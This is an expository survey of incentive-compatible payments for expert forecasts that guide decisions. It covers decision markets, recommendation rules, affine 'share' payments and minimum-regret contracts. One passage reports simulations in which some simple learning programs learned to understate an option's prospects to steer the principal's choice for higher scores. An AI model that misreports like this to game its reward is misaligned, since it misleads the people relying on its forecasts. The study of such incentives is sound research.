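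The risks are divided differently, though. As long as traders only buy, they can lose no more than they have paid, so nobody has to collect debts from them. But the principal can't know her largest possible loss in advance, because traders can buy any number of securities on an action that later turns out to be unlikely. Wang and Pfeiffer show that other trading arrangements can shift this risk back to the traders or to outside insurers.

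The scheme can also train software. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) reports simulations in which a principal chooses between two urns and wants one that contains mostly red balls. Simple learning programs each see one or a few balls drawn from the urns, report probabilities, and adjust their reports to increase their scores. When the principal took the better-looking urn 90% of the time and divided each score by the probability of choosing that urn, the programs learned to report almost exactly the right probabilities. Her choices were noticeably worse than they could have been, because she took the other urn 10% of the time.

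The same simulations included a principal who always took the better-looking urn. A single program could then earn more by understating the prospects of the urn it had no information on, so that she would choose the other one. Some programs learned to do this, but most learned to report accurately, although this earned them less. A small understatement usually doesn't change her choice, so a program that improves by small steps has trouble finding one large enough to increase its earnings. These programs had only a dozen adjustable numbers each, so their failure to find the profitable understatement is weak evidence about more capable learners.

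### Asking only for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative for a principal who won't choose at random. She asks a single expert only to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. She then takes that action, observes the outcome, and pays him according to his forecast and the outcome. He makes no forecasts about the other actions, so she has no other forecasts to test.

The simplest version pays the expert a share of the profit. Like the lump sum for success, this makes him want the principal to take the best action, but the payment is not calculated from his forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the same point in a more general setting: if a forecaster's score is the utility the principal obtains, his expected score is her expected utility, even if she responds to his forecast partly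 at random.

Chen and colleagues find out which other payments work by starting from the principal's preferences between probability distributions over outcomes, such as whether she prefers an even chance of 100 or 0 to a certain 40. A payment is a recommendation rule for her preferences if, whatever the expert believes, every recommendation that maximizes his expected payment is one she would most prefer if she shared his beliefs.

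Whether such a rule exists depends on how the principal ranks the distributions. A weak utility representation assigns a number to each distribution, and if she strictly prefers one distribution to another, the preferred one gets the higher number. The representation is convex if the number for a mixture of two distributions is never more than the average of their numbers, weighted as in the mixture.

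Expected utility always qualifies, because the expected utility of a mixture is exactly the average of the expected utilities of its parts. This holds even for a risk-averse principal, whose utility rises more and more slowly with her wealth, because convexity concerns how her valuation changes with the probabilities. But a risk-averse principal should pay the expert a share of her utility, since a share of the profit would lead him to recommend gambles that are too risky for her.

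A parent with one toy and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child outright. The mixture then ranks above both of its parts, which no convex function can represent, so the parent's preferences fall outside the condition. When a convex representation exists, a mixture is never better than its best part, so the expert can always recommend a single action.

If the principal has at least two actions, a recommendation rule exists exactly when her preferences have a convex weak utility representation whose slope is defined everywhere, which is a technical condition (Theorem 5.3).

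One direction of the proof constructs the payment by putting the convex function G that represents the principal's preferences into the convex form, which gives an ordinary proper scoring rule. Whatever action the expert recommends, he does best to forecast its outcome honestly. If he believes that the action leads to the distribution q, his expected payment is G(q). He therefore recommends the action with the highest G(q), which is one of the principal's most preferred actions because G is higher for any distribution that she strictly prefers.

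The other direction starts from an arbitrary payment rule. Let V(q) be the highest expected payment the expert can get from any forecast when the outcome follows the distribution q. Like the honest expected payment under a proper scoring rule, V is the maximum of a set of linear functions, so it is convex.

Now suppose that her preferences have no convex representation. V is convex, so it can't represent them, and there must be two distributions, q₁ and q₂, such that she strictly prefers q₂ but V(q₁) is at least as high as V(q₂). An expert who believes that one action leads to q₁ and all the others lead to q₂ expects to be paid at least as much for recommending the first action as for any other. Recommending a random mixture can't improve on this, because the convexity of V means that a mixture is worth no more to him than the better of its parts. The action that is worse for her is therefore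 among his best recommendations, so the payment isn't a recommendation rule.

The same argument shows that an expert who gives recommendations can't be neutral. Under any recommendation rule, V must represent the principal's preferences, so he always expects to be paid more when she takes an action that she strictly prefers. She can follow his advice without any random draw because he has a stake in the result.

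This arrangement works for one expert at a time. Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine recommendations from several experts and how to credit each of them. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest giving one expert a share of the profit and having that expert privately reveal a piece of evidence about the actions. The principal pays the other experts for predicting that evidence. Their pay doesn't depend on her choice, so she can always take the best action. The scheme requires that the evidence be related to the true outcome and that the first expert not collude with the others.

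### When the principal also gets the forecast

A recommendation rule leads the principal to the right action but, like the profit share, may not reward an accurate forecast. Corollary 5.5 shows that she can have both if her preferences have a strictly convex weak utility representation. There is then a recommendation rule under which the expert also loses by misstating any part of the outcome distribution for the action he recommends. The construction is the same as before, but G is now strictly convex, so the scoring rule built from it is strictly proper.

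This condition suits a principal who values predictability for its own sake. Suppose she ranks distributions by their expected utility plus ten times the sum of the squared probabilities, which is higher when the outcome is more certain. A is then worth 50 + 5 = 55 to her, and B is worth 40 + 10 = 50. She can pay the expert in proportion to the utility obtained plus ten times the quadratic score of his forecast. He then recommends A and has a strict incentive to report its even odds.

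Under the same payment, the expert could mislead a principal who cares only about expected utility. If B yielded 46 instead of 40, he would expect 56 from recommending B and 55 from recommending A, so he would recommend B, the worse action. Giving the quadratic score less weight would make such mistakes smaller but also weaken his reason to forecast accurately. With three or more outcomes, no strictly convex function ranks all distributions as expected utility does, so the corollary doesn't help her. According to the summary in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer found in 2020 that when the report drives the decision, the expert has reason to be truthful only about the expected utility of the action he recommends.

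## 2020: why only expected utility can be elicited, and why pay must be affine in it

When an action can only succeed or fail, Othman and Sandholm's payment gives the expert a strict incentive to tell the principal everything she needs to know about the action she takes. In work presented at the WINE conference in 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied actions with more than two possible outcomes. A principal who always takes the best action can still give the expert a strict incentive to name that action and state its expected utility, but not to be honest about anything else in his forecast for it. His pay must also be affine in her utility, meaning that it equals the utility she obtains times a nonnegative slope, plus a constant. His report may determine both the slope and the constant.

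Under the quadratic score, the expert recommends the action whose outcome is easiest to predict, even if it is a bad one.

The principal could try to fix this by paying him the utility she obtains plus the quadratic score. For action A, which yields 100 or 0 with equal chance, he would expect 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. For an action that yields 49.8 for certain, he would expect 50.8, so he would recommend it even though it is worse for her. If she gave the quadratic score a tenth of the weight, he would no longer make this mistake, but he would still prefer a certain 49.98 to A. However small the weight, he can still choose a more predictable action over a better one if their expected utilities are close enough. The theorem shows that every payment that strictly rewards such details has this problem.

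The proof is easiest to follow when the principal has no information of her own. As in the recommendation scheme of Chen and colleagues, the expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and his pay depends on the forecast and the outcome. An honest report recommends an action with the highest expected utility and states his real beliefs about its outcome. The payment is proper if an honest report maximizes his expected pay, whatever he believes.

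### Equally good actions must pay the same

Suppose there is also an action C, which yields 50 for certain. A and C have the same expected utility, so the principal is indifferent between them, but C's outcome is far easier to predict. The proof first shows that an honest expert must expect the same payment from both.

Let V(P) be the payment an expert expects from reporting honestly on an action whose outcome follows the distribution P. As with an ordinary proper scoring rule, V is convex, because the expected payment from each report is linear in the expert's beliefs and V is the maximum of these linear functions. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* derives many of the earlier results about decisions from the same observation.

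A convex function can't jump, except perhaps at the edge of its domain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a direct argument for this. Suppose V were 0.5 for a 50% chance of yielding 100 rather than 0, but only 0.4 for any chance just below 50%. An expert who believed the chance was 49.99% could report 50% and expect a payment of almost exactly 0.5, because such a small change in the probabilities hardly changes the average. He would gain nearly 0.1 by lying, so the payment wouldn't be proper.

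Now compare C with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, here 100 and 0. Suppose the expert believes that one action yields 50 for certain and every other action has a 49% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields 0. The certain 50 is better for the principal, so the expert must expect at least as much pay from recommending it honestly as from recommending a gamble. The same is true if the chance is 49.9% or 49.99%. If it is 51% or 50.01%, the gambles are better for the principal, so the expert must expect at least as much pay from recommending one of them as from recommending the certain 50.

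So V(C) is at least the value of V at every gamble just below 50%, and at most its value at every gamble just above. V is continuous, so these values approach V(A), the value at exactly 50%, from both sides. Therefore V(C) = V(A).

The same comparison works for any action whose expected utility lies strictly between the worst and best outcomes, so an honest expert's expected payment depends only on expected utility (Lemma B.3). The quadratic score violates this condition because it pays an honest expert 0.5 on average for A and 1 for C.

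When two actions are exactly equally good, the principal doesn't care which one the expert recommends. The expert's expected payment must still be the same for both, because she does care when one is even slightly better.

### Misreporting anything but the expected utility costs nothing

Now suppose the expert recommends A but forecasts a 25% chance of 100, a 25% chance of 0, and a 50% chance of 50. This forecast is an even blend of A's distribution and C's, so its expected utility is also 50. An honest expert must therefore expect the same payment, v, whether the true distribution is A's, C's or the blend.

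If the blended forecast were true, an expert who reported it would expect to earn v. Drawing an outcome from the blend is like tossing a coin and then drawing from A or from C, so v is the average of what the expert would expect to earn by reporting the blend if A's distribution were true and what they would expect if C's were. Neither amount can exceed v, because the expert would expect v from an honest report in either case and can't expect more by lying. Since the two amounts average v, both must equal v. An expert who believes that A has even odds therefore loses nothing by reporting the blend.

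The general proof has the same form. Let P be the expert's belief about the recommended action and P̂ a false forecast with the same expected utility. If P̂ gives some chance to every outcome that he considers possible, it can be written as a mixture of P and some third distribution P′:

P̂ = λP + (1 − λ)P′

where λ is a small positive number. P′ must also have the same expected utility. Let E_P[s(P̂)] be what the report P̂ earns on average if outcomes follow P. Then

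V(P̂) = λ · E_P[s(P̂)] + (1 − λ) · E_P′[s(P̂)]

By properness, the two averages on the right are at most V(P) and V(P′), which both equal V(P̂). So neither can be less than V(P̂), and the false forecast earns exactly as much as the truth. This is Theorem 3.1, the paper's central result.

### Why the payment is a straight line in utility

Suppose a fire or a flood could destroy a project's whole value, and the principal considers both equally bad. If the expert shifts some probability from fire to flood, the project's expected utility doesn't change, so neither does the expected payment from a given report. The payment must therefore be the same after either disaster, as long as the report gives both a positive probability (Lemma 3.2). Except when the report gives an outcome zero probability, the payment can depend on the outcome only through its utility.

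Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this dependence is affine by replacing a random utility with its average and proving that the expected payment stays the same (Lemma 4.1). Their proof lets utility be any real number, so an outcome with that average utility is always available. When the list of outcomes is fixed, we can make the same comparison in reverse by replacing an outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that has the same expected utility.

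Take any report that has an expected utility of 50 and gives every outcome some chance. Let s(0), s(40) and s(100) be the payments it earns when the utility turns out to be 0, 40 or 100. Suppose the expert actually believes that the action yields 40 with chance 5/6 and 100 with chance 1/6, which also has an expected utility of 50. Now replace the 40 with a gamble that yields 100 with chance 0.4 and otherwise 0. This gamble is also worth 40 on average. The total chance of 100 becomes 1/2 and so does the chance of 0, which is A's distribution. By Theorem 3.1, the report earns the same on average under both beliefs:

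5/6 · s(40) + 1/6 · s(100) = 1/2 · s(100) + 1/2 · s(0)

Solving for s(40) gives

s(40) = 0.4 · s(100) + 0.6 · s(0)

So the payment for a utility of 40 lies exactly 40% of the way from the payment for 0 to the payment for 100. The same reasoning applies to every other outcome and every other reported expected utility. The payment must therefore have the form

s = f · y + g

where y is the utility obtained, and the slope f and the constant g depend only on the report.

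The slope can't be negative. Suppose that after an honest report about A, the expert's pay fell by one unit for each extra unit of utility. He could then give the same forecast but recommend B, which yields only 40 on average, 10 less than A, and expect to be paid 10 more. If the slope is zero, he has no reason to prefer one recommendation to another, but if it is positive, he strictly prefers to recommend the best action.

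Othman and Sandholm's payment has this form. If we measure utility in hundreds, so that y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the reported expected utility, the payment is 2my − m², with slope 2m and constant −m². The formula works for any number of outcomes, and an honest expert still expects m². Oesterheld and Conitzer find every combination of slope and constant that keeps the expert honest, and they describe each as a schedule of prices for shares in the outcome.

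The table compares this payment with the quadratic score when the expert recommends A and believes that it has even odds.

| Forecast for A | Reported expected utility | Expected quadratic score | Expected value of 2my − m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 0, equally likely (honest) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% chance of 100, 50% of 50, 25% of 0 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 50 for certain | 50 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
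| 60% chance of 100, 40% of 0 | 60 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The quadratic score penalizes all three false forecasts, but the affine payment penalizes only the last, which misstates the expected utility. In the third row, the expert predicts an outcome he is sure won't happen, and the affine payment doesn't penalize him for it.

### What the principal can't find out

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the principal can't, for example, strictly reward an honest report of how variable the utility is or of the probability of a particular outcome, such as a disaster.

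Suppose a company is considering a chemical plant. The expert believes that the plant has a 99% chance of yielding 60 and a 1% chance of an accident that yields −940, so its expected utility is 50. He could falsely report that the plant will almost certainly yield 50, with a one-in-a-million chance of the accident and about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of yielding 60. That forecast also gives an expected utility of 50, so under any proper payment he expects to earn as much from it as from an honest report.

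If the expert's pay has a positive slope, an accident would cut it sharply, so he has a reason to count the accident when he works out the plant's expected utility and decides what to recommend. But the contract gives him no reason to mention the accident or to hide it, so even a slight motive outside the contract could decide what he says. He might leave the accident out to save time or to avoid an awkward meeting.

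Eliciting only the expected utility is enough for a principal who cares about nothing else and has no other decision to make. But a company that builds a chemical plant must also decide whether to install a safety system, and for that it needs to know the risk of an accident.

She can recover some of the missing information by including these further decisions in the question. Suppose the safety system would lower the plant's normal yield from 60 to 55 but limit the damage from an accident to −40. The expected utility would rise from 50 to about 54. If she lists the plant with the system as a separate action, the expert has a strict incentive to recommend it. She can then infer that he puts the chance of an accident above about 0.55%, because below that the system would reduce expected utility. She still doesn't learn whether he puts it at 1% or 2%, unless another available action would be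 best at one of those probabilities but not the other.

The payment also gives the expert no reason to investigate a risk when what he learns wouldn't change his recommendation or its expected utility. If he already knows that the plant is worth 50 on average, he earns nothing more by finding out whether its yield is steady or it has a small chance of disaster.

Forecasts about things the recommendation can't affect don't have this problem. In the full version of the model, the principal privately observes some evidence, such as the result of a market survey, before she acts, and the expert also predicts what it will show. She can pay him the quadratic score for this prediction, because his recommendation doesn't change the evidence.

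### Why principals with other preferences can learn more

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result of Chen and colleagues. They showed that a principal can get both the best recommendation and a full, honest forecast of its outcome if a strictly convex function represents her preferences between distributions. No such function exists for a principal who maximizes expected utility when there are three or more outcomes.

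No strictly convex function G can represent her preferences. G would have to rank the certain 50 above every gamble with less than a 50% chance of 100 and below every gamble with more. By the same argument as for V, it would then have to assign A and C the same value. It would have to assign that value to their blend too, because the blend's expected utility is also 50. But a strictly convex function assigns a blend of two different distributions less than the average of their values.

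With only two outcomes, worth 0 and 100, this contradiction doesn't arise. Only one distribution has an expected utility of 50, so there are no equally good distributions to mix. The function p², where p is the chance of success, is strictly convex and ranks actions correctly. The payment is also automatically affine, since a straight line passes through any two points. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their results on what can be elicited are trivial in this case.

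Chen and colleagues showed only that a strictly convex representation is enough. They left open whether a principal without one could still reward a full forecast. Theorem 3.1 rules this out for a principal who maximizes expected utility over three or more outcomes.

The theorem doesn't apply to a principal who values predictability for its own sake, because she isn't indifferent between A and C. If she prefers C, an expert can expect higher pay for recommending C without misleading her.

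### Conditions under which the principal can learn more

The theorem assumes that the principal always follows the recommendation. If she is willing to choose partly at random, the scheme of Chen and colleagues strictly rewards honest forecasts about all the actions.

It also matters that the principal sees only the outcome of the action she takes. An investor can look up how a stock performed whether or not she bought it, so she can score the forecasts for every stock she considered. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a payment for recommendations in this situation. Whether or not the principal follows his advice, the expert receives what the recommended action is worth to her, given an outcome that her decision doesn't affect.

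The proof also allows the expert to hold any beliefs, including ones that make two actions almost equally good. Suppose the principal knew that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least 10. She could then pay the utility she obtains plus ten times the quadratic score. Recommending a worse action would lower the utility part of the expert's expected pay by at least 10, and he would always gain less than 10 from choosing an action whose outcome is easier to predict. He would therefore have a strict incentive to recommend the best action and report his full beliefs about its outcome. However, the principal would have to know about the gap before hearing from him.

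The principal may also know that the expert can't change her decision. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one of two experts sometimes knows which action is best, and when he names it, the principal always takes it. She can then safely pay the other expert the plain quadratic score for forecasting that action's outcome, since that forecast doesn't affect her decision.

The theorem can also fail if the expert's reward isn't a single number. Suppose he receives two rewards, and the first takes absolute priority. The first is a payment proportional to the principal's utility. The second is the quadratic score, which he considers only when choosing between reports that give him the same expected payment. He would recommend one of the best actions and describe its outcome honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that their result depends on real numbers being unable to represent such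 a ranking.

Money doesn't work like this, because a large enough gain in the second reward would make up for a small loss in the first. The closest the principal can come is to pay the expert her utility plus a small weight times the quadratic score. He might then still give a bad recommendation, but it would never lower her expected utility by more than that weight. The incentive to give a full forecast would also be weak. With a weight of 0.1, giving the blended forecast for A instead of the honest one would lower his expected payment of about 50 by less than 0.04, and a busy expert might not think the extra accuracy worth the trouble.

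The theorem also has exceptions at the boundaries. The principal may fine the expert heavily if the outcome is one he called impossible. An honest expert never has to pay the fine, so the payment remains proper. If he believed that A had even odds, he would then lose by forecasting 50 with certainty. But he could avoid the fine by giving every outcome at least a one-in-a-million chance, so the principal would learn very little more. The theorem also excludes actions certain to lead to the best or worst possible utility, because the proof compares each action with a slightly better gamble and a slightly worse one.

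### Conditions under which even an affine payment fails

The expert must care only about his average payment. Suppose instead that he values money by its square root and receives one unit of money per unit of the principal's utility. He values A at half the square root of 100, which is 5, and B at the square root of 40, which is about 6.3, so he recommends B, which is worse for the principal. If she knew his attitude to risk, she could pay him the square of her utility. The square root would undo the square, so he would value A at 50 and B at 40. When an expert dislikes risk, the value he places on the payment must therefore be affine in her utility, rather than the payment itself.

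Such corrections depend on knowing how the expert makes decisions. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, note that earlier corrections for ordinary scoring rules allow for attitudes to money but still assume that people maximize expected utility. But many people also give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, shows that such people misreport their beliefs even when the scoring rule is tailored to how they value money.

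The expert must also have no stake of his own in the decision. If a supplier secretly offers him 15 to get B chosen, and his payment equals the principal's utility, he gets 50 from A and 55 from B (40 from the payment plus 15 from the supplier), so he recommends B. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* studies how to compensate experts who have preferences of their own.

Finally, the principal must be able to measure the utility she obtains. Random errors do no harm if they average zero whichever action she takes, because they then cancel out in the expected value of an affine payment. But if her accounts overstate B's results by 15, the effect is the same as that of the supplier's bribe, because the expert is paid according to the accounts and so recommends the action that will look best in them.

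## 2020: the full set of honest payments, described as shares in the outcome

To keep an expert honest, his pay must be a nonnegative slope times the principal's utility, plus a constant. His report may set both, but most ways of setting them would give him a reason to lie. If a report of 0.5 gave a slope of 1 and a report of 0.9 gave a slope of 2, with the same constant, everyone would report 0.9. Oesterheld and Conitzer found exactly which ways keep the expert honest. Each amounts to a price list for shares in the principal's project, where a share pays the expert one unit of money per unit of utility she obtains.

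In the examples below, utilities run from 0 to 1, so action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.4.

### The formula and its proof

The expert recommends an action and reports its expected utility, m. The principal takes the action and obtains utility y. By Theorem 5.1, a payment is proper exactly when it has the form

payment = F(m) + f(m) · (y − m)

where F is a convex function and f(m), its slope at m, is never negative. This is the convex form of an ordinary proper scoring rule, with two changes. The expected utility replaces the full forecast, and F may never fall.

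Such a payment is proper. Suppose the expert recommends an action that he believes is worth μ, but reports its value as m. He expects to be paid F(m) + f(m)(μ − m). As with an ordinary scoring rule, this is the height at μ of the line that touches F at m, so it is at most F(μ), which he can expect if he reports μ. Because F never falls, F(μ) is highest when he recommends the best action. He therefore can't gain by misstating an action's value, recommending a worse action, or doing both.

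Conversely, suppose the payment f(m)·y + g(m) is proper, and let F(m) = f(m)·m + g(m) be the payment an honest expert expects. Substituting for g gives the formula above. For each fixed report, the expert's expected payment is a straight line as a function of the expected value of y. As with an ordinary scoring rule, F is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex and f is its slope.

If the slope is always positive, the expert loses by recommending a worse action. If F is strictly convex, he also loses by misstating the value of the action he recommends.

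Theorem 5.2 shows that the slope determines everything else except a constant, because F is the area under f. The principal can choose any nonnegative f that never decreases. The simplest choice that rewards accuracy is f(m) = m. Then F(m) = m²/2, and the payment is

m(y − m) + m²/2 = my − m²/2

This is half of the payment that Othman and Sandholm proposed for projects that succeed or fail.

### Buying shares until the price equals their value

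We can also read my − m²/2 as a purchase. By reporting m, the expert buys m shares that each pay y, and the principal charges him m²/2 for them. He would pay the same total if the principal sold him the shares in tiny slices, charging q per share for the next slice when he already holds q shares.

An expert who recommends A thinks a share is worth 0.5, so he buys until the price reaches 0.5. He has then paid 0.125 for half a share that he expects to pay 0.25, so his expected profit is 0.125. The principal can infer from the quantity he bought that he values A at 0.5.

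Suppose he claims that A is worth 0.7. He buys another 0.2 of a share at prices between 0.5 and 0.7. The average price is 0.6, but he thinks a share is worth only 0.5, so he expects to lose 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 on this purchase and to make 0.105 in total. If he claims 0.3 instead, he stops buying too early and gives up the same amount. If he recommends B, a share is worth only 0.4, so he buys 0.4 of a share and expects a profit of 0.08. His recommendation decides which action the shares depend on, so he prefers to recommend A.

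Theorems 5.4 and 5.5 extend this reading to every proper payment. The slope f(m) is the number of shares the expert holds after reporting m, and m is the price at which he stops buying. Two reports that give him the same number of shares must cost the same, because otherwise he would always make the cheaper one (Lemma 5.3). The price list and the formula in Theorem 5.1 describe the same payment. An honest expert's shares are worth m × f(m) to him, which is the sum of the total price he pays and the profit he keeps. For A, the shares are worth 0.25, the total price is 0.125 and the profit is 0.125.

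A similar equivalence holds for ordinary forecasts. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) point out in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* that reporting a forecast under a proper scoring rule is the same as choosing a contract from a menu, and that the choice reveals the expert's belief.

The table compares four ways of offering shares.

| Offer | Honest about A | Claims 0.7 for A | Recommends B honestly |
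|---|---|---|---|
| One share, free | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One share, for sale at 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shares at a rising price | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.08 |
| Half a share free, more at the same rising price | 0.375 | 0.355 | 0.28 |

If the expert is given a free share, the principal learns only which action the expert thinks is best. If the expert can instead buy one share at 0.45, the principal also learns whether the expert thinks the recommended action is worth more than 0.45. But if the expert thinks every action is worth less than that, he buys nothing and has no reason to recommend the best one. With the rising price, the expert's purchase shows exactly how much he thinks the action is worth.

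The last row shows that the principal can adjust two incentives separately. With the free half share, the expert loses 0.095 rather than 0.045 by recommending B instead of A, but his loss from claiming 0.7 for A stays at 0.02. How much he cares about the recommendation depends on the number of shares he receives, while how much he cares about stating the value correctly depends on how quickly that number grows with his report.

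### What the principal can choose

The principal can decide how many shares to give away, how many to sell, and at what prices. She can also add a salary or charge an entry fee, since a constant doesn't affect the expert's incentives. If she most needs to know whether a project is worth more than 0.5, for example, she can offer many shares at prices near 0.5, so that the expert expects to lose a lot of money from even a small misstatement around that value.

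She can't give the expert a negative number of shares, since the slope can't be negative. She also can't use different prices for different actions. If she paid a bonus of 0.05 for recommending B under the rising price, he would expect 0.13 from B and only 0.125 from A.

The principal also cannot offer a discount for buying more. Suppose the expert can buy up to one share, at a price that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as he buys. If he values a share at 0.5 and stops when the price reaches 0.5, he has paid more than 0.5 per share for everything he owns, and expects to lose 0.125. He would break even by buying nothing or by buying the whole share. The payment that satisfied Othman and Sandholm's stated conditions but made the honest report the worst one had the same defect, because the expert's stake shrank as his reported chance of success rose.

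No price list removes the limit on what she can elicit, because a share in A is worth 0.5 whether A is a gamble or a certainty.

### Shares that depend on the principal's own evidence

Sometimes the principal will see evidence of her own, such as the result of a market survey, before she acts. She can ask the expert what to do after each possible result and, for each one, offer shares that pay only if it occurs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these Arrow-Debreu shares, after the securities in economic theory that pay only in one state of the world.

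Suppose the expert thinks the survey is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. He gives A a 70% chance of success after a favorable result and a 30% chance after an unfavorable one, so he recommends A in the first case and B in the second. A share that pays only after a favorable result is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to him, and one that pays only after an unfavorable result is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the principal sells both kinds at the rising price, the expert buys 0.35 of the first and 0.2 of the second.

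These quantities mix his view of the survey with his view of the actions. To separate them, the principal also pays him the quadratic score for forecasting the survey result. Once she knows that he gives a favorable result a 50% chance, she can divide 0.35 by 0.5 to find that he values A at 0.7 in that case.

### Paying the expert to find out

These results don't determine how many shares the principal should offer. A proper payment remains proper if she divides it by a trillion, and an expert who already knows the answer and cares only about money would still prefer to be honest. But experts usually have to do research, and such a small payment wouldn't cover its cost.

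*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* treats payment for effort and payment for forecasts that drive decisions as separate lines of research. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) credits Demski and Sappington (1987) with the first study of optimal incentives for gathering information. In *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, Clemen (2002) used the fact that strictly proper scoring rules reward expertise as well as honesty. Under certain conditions, a decision maker can set the reward so that the expert gathers as much information as she would want, but she must know a great deal about the expert's costs to do so. Clemen suggests that this is a reason to employ experts in-house instead of hiring consultants.

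A principal who doesn't know the cost of research can look for the payment that makes research most worthwhile within her budget. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for forecasts that don't influence the outcome. It restricts payments to between 0 and 1 and maximizes how much research raises the forecaster's expected payment.

For a single quantity, the best rule has a V-shaped curve of honest expected pay, with its lowest point at the forecast the forecaster would make without research. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and research would move his estimate to 60% or 40%. The best rule pays 1 if the outcome he called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. He expects to earn 0.6 with research and 0.5 without it, so he would spend up to 0.1 on the research. Under a quadratic score that also pays between 0 and 1, he expects 0.76 with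 research and 0.75 without it, so he would spend at most 0.01. The disadvantage of the V-shaped rule is that a forecaster who believes 60% earns just as much by reporting 90%.

This rule pays the forecaster for correctly predicting failure. If his forecast decided which action the principal took, he could profit from a bad action. Suppose his pay must still lie between 0 and 1 but may never fall as her utility rises. The strongest incentive in this example comes from paying him 0.5 if he forecasts 50% or less, and her realized utility if he forecasts more. This is a salary of 0.5 plus the option to buy one share at 0.5. He expects 0.55 with research and 0.5 without it, so the most he would spend on research falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

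The principal doesn't need to pay the expert in shares if his report can't change the truth and she eventually learns the truth regardless of what he reports. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) shows that the best contract in its version of this case pays the expert only when his report is correct.

### Why half a share limits the principal's regret

In their companion paper *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who doesn't know what research is possible, what it costs, or whether the expert has done it. She sees only his report and the outcome of the action she then takes. They measure her utility relative to what she would expect without any research, and require that an expert who has learned nothing and honestly says so doesn't lose money on average.

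The principal's regret is the difference between her result and the first-best solution, which is what she would get if she could order the most worthwhile research and reimburse only its cost. She has no probabilities to assign to the possible costs, so she looks for the payment that minimizes her largest possible regret.

Suppose the expert can do one piece of research, which would raise the principal's expected utility by 100, measured in money. If she offers him a fixed share of the gain, two cases are especially bad for her. The research may cost him nothing, in which case she pays him his share unnecessarily. Or it may cost him slightly more than his share, so he doesn't do it.

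| Expert's share | Regret if research is free | Regret if it costs just more than his share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | almost 90 |
| 50% | 50 | almost 50 |
| 90% | 90 | almost 10 |

If the expert receives a half share, the principal's regret is at most half the value of the first-best research, even if the expert can choose among many kinds of research. Let the first-best research be worth v and cost c. The expert could do it and expect v/2 − c after costs, so whatever he chooses must leave him at least that much. His half of the gain is therefore at least v/2 − c, and the principal receives an equal half. The first-best solution would have given her v − c, which is at most v/2 more than she receives.

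Theorem 2 shows that no other payment gives a better guarantee, and that essentially only the half share gives this one. The proof compares two cases in which the research is worth v to the principal. If the research is free, paying the expert more than v/2 on average would break the guarantee. If it costs just under v/2, she must pay him at least v/2 or he won't do it. She can't tell these cases apart, so his expected pay must be exactly v/2 whenever the research is worth v, whatever else it reveals. As in the earlier theorem about honest advice, his expected pay then depends only on her expected utility, so the payment must be a linear function of her utility.

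Neither asking for detailed forecasts nor choosing actions at random improves the guarantee. With n experts, each receives 1/(n + 1) of the gain, and the bound on the principal's regret rises to n/(n + 1) of the value of the first-best research.

Half is a large share to give the expert, and it reflects how little the principal is assumed to know. If she knows that research never costs more than 4% of what it is worth, giving the expert a 20% share guarantees her at least 64 out of 100, compared with 46 if she gives him half. This follows from a result that Oesterheld and Conitzer trace to Chassang and Carroll. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) studies a principal who instead finds a good payment by dealing with an expert repeatedly.

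If she knew both the value and the cost, she could do better still by selling the expert the whole gain for a fixed fee. For research worth 100 that costs 30, she could charge him just under 70. He would do the research because he would keep everything it produced, and she would get almost the first-best result. Papireddygari and Waggoner note that such arrangements often let a principal pay nothing on average and transfer all the risk to the expert. They rule out these arrangements by requiring that the expert never owe the principal money.

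### Problems with paying in shares

A rising price rewards accurate estimates of expected utility, but it can also reward research that doesn't help the principal. Suppose a test would reveal whether A's chance of success is 60% or 40%, each equally likely. The principal doesn't need the test, because A is as good as B even at 40%. But under the payment my − m²/2, the test raises the expert's expected pay from 0.125 to 0.13.

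Suppose he could instead investigate a third action, which has a 10% chance of being worth 0.55 and is otherwise worth nothing. The investigation is worth 0.005 to the principal but raises his expected pay by only about 0.0026, so he would rather do the useless test. With a fixed share, he would gain only from the investigation. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, fixed shares are the only payments that reward honest recommendations without ever making irrelevant evidence more attractive to the expert than relevant evidence. A principal who wants to know what to expect from an action must therefore accept some risk that the expert will prefer irrelevant research.

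A share in the gain can also leave the expert in debt. Suppose the principal would have taken B without advice, and she pays the expert half of whatever she gets above 0.4. If he recommends A, he receives 0.3 when it succeeds and owes her 0.2 when it fails. If she cancelled the debt, he would have a reason to recommend risky actions even when B is better for her. For example, an action with a 35% chance of yielding 1 is worse for her than B, but he would expect 0.105 from recommending it and nothing from recommending B.

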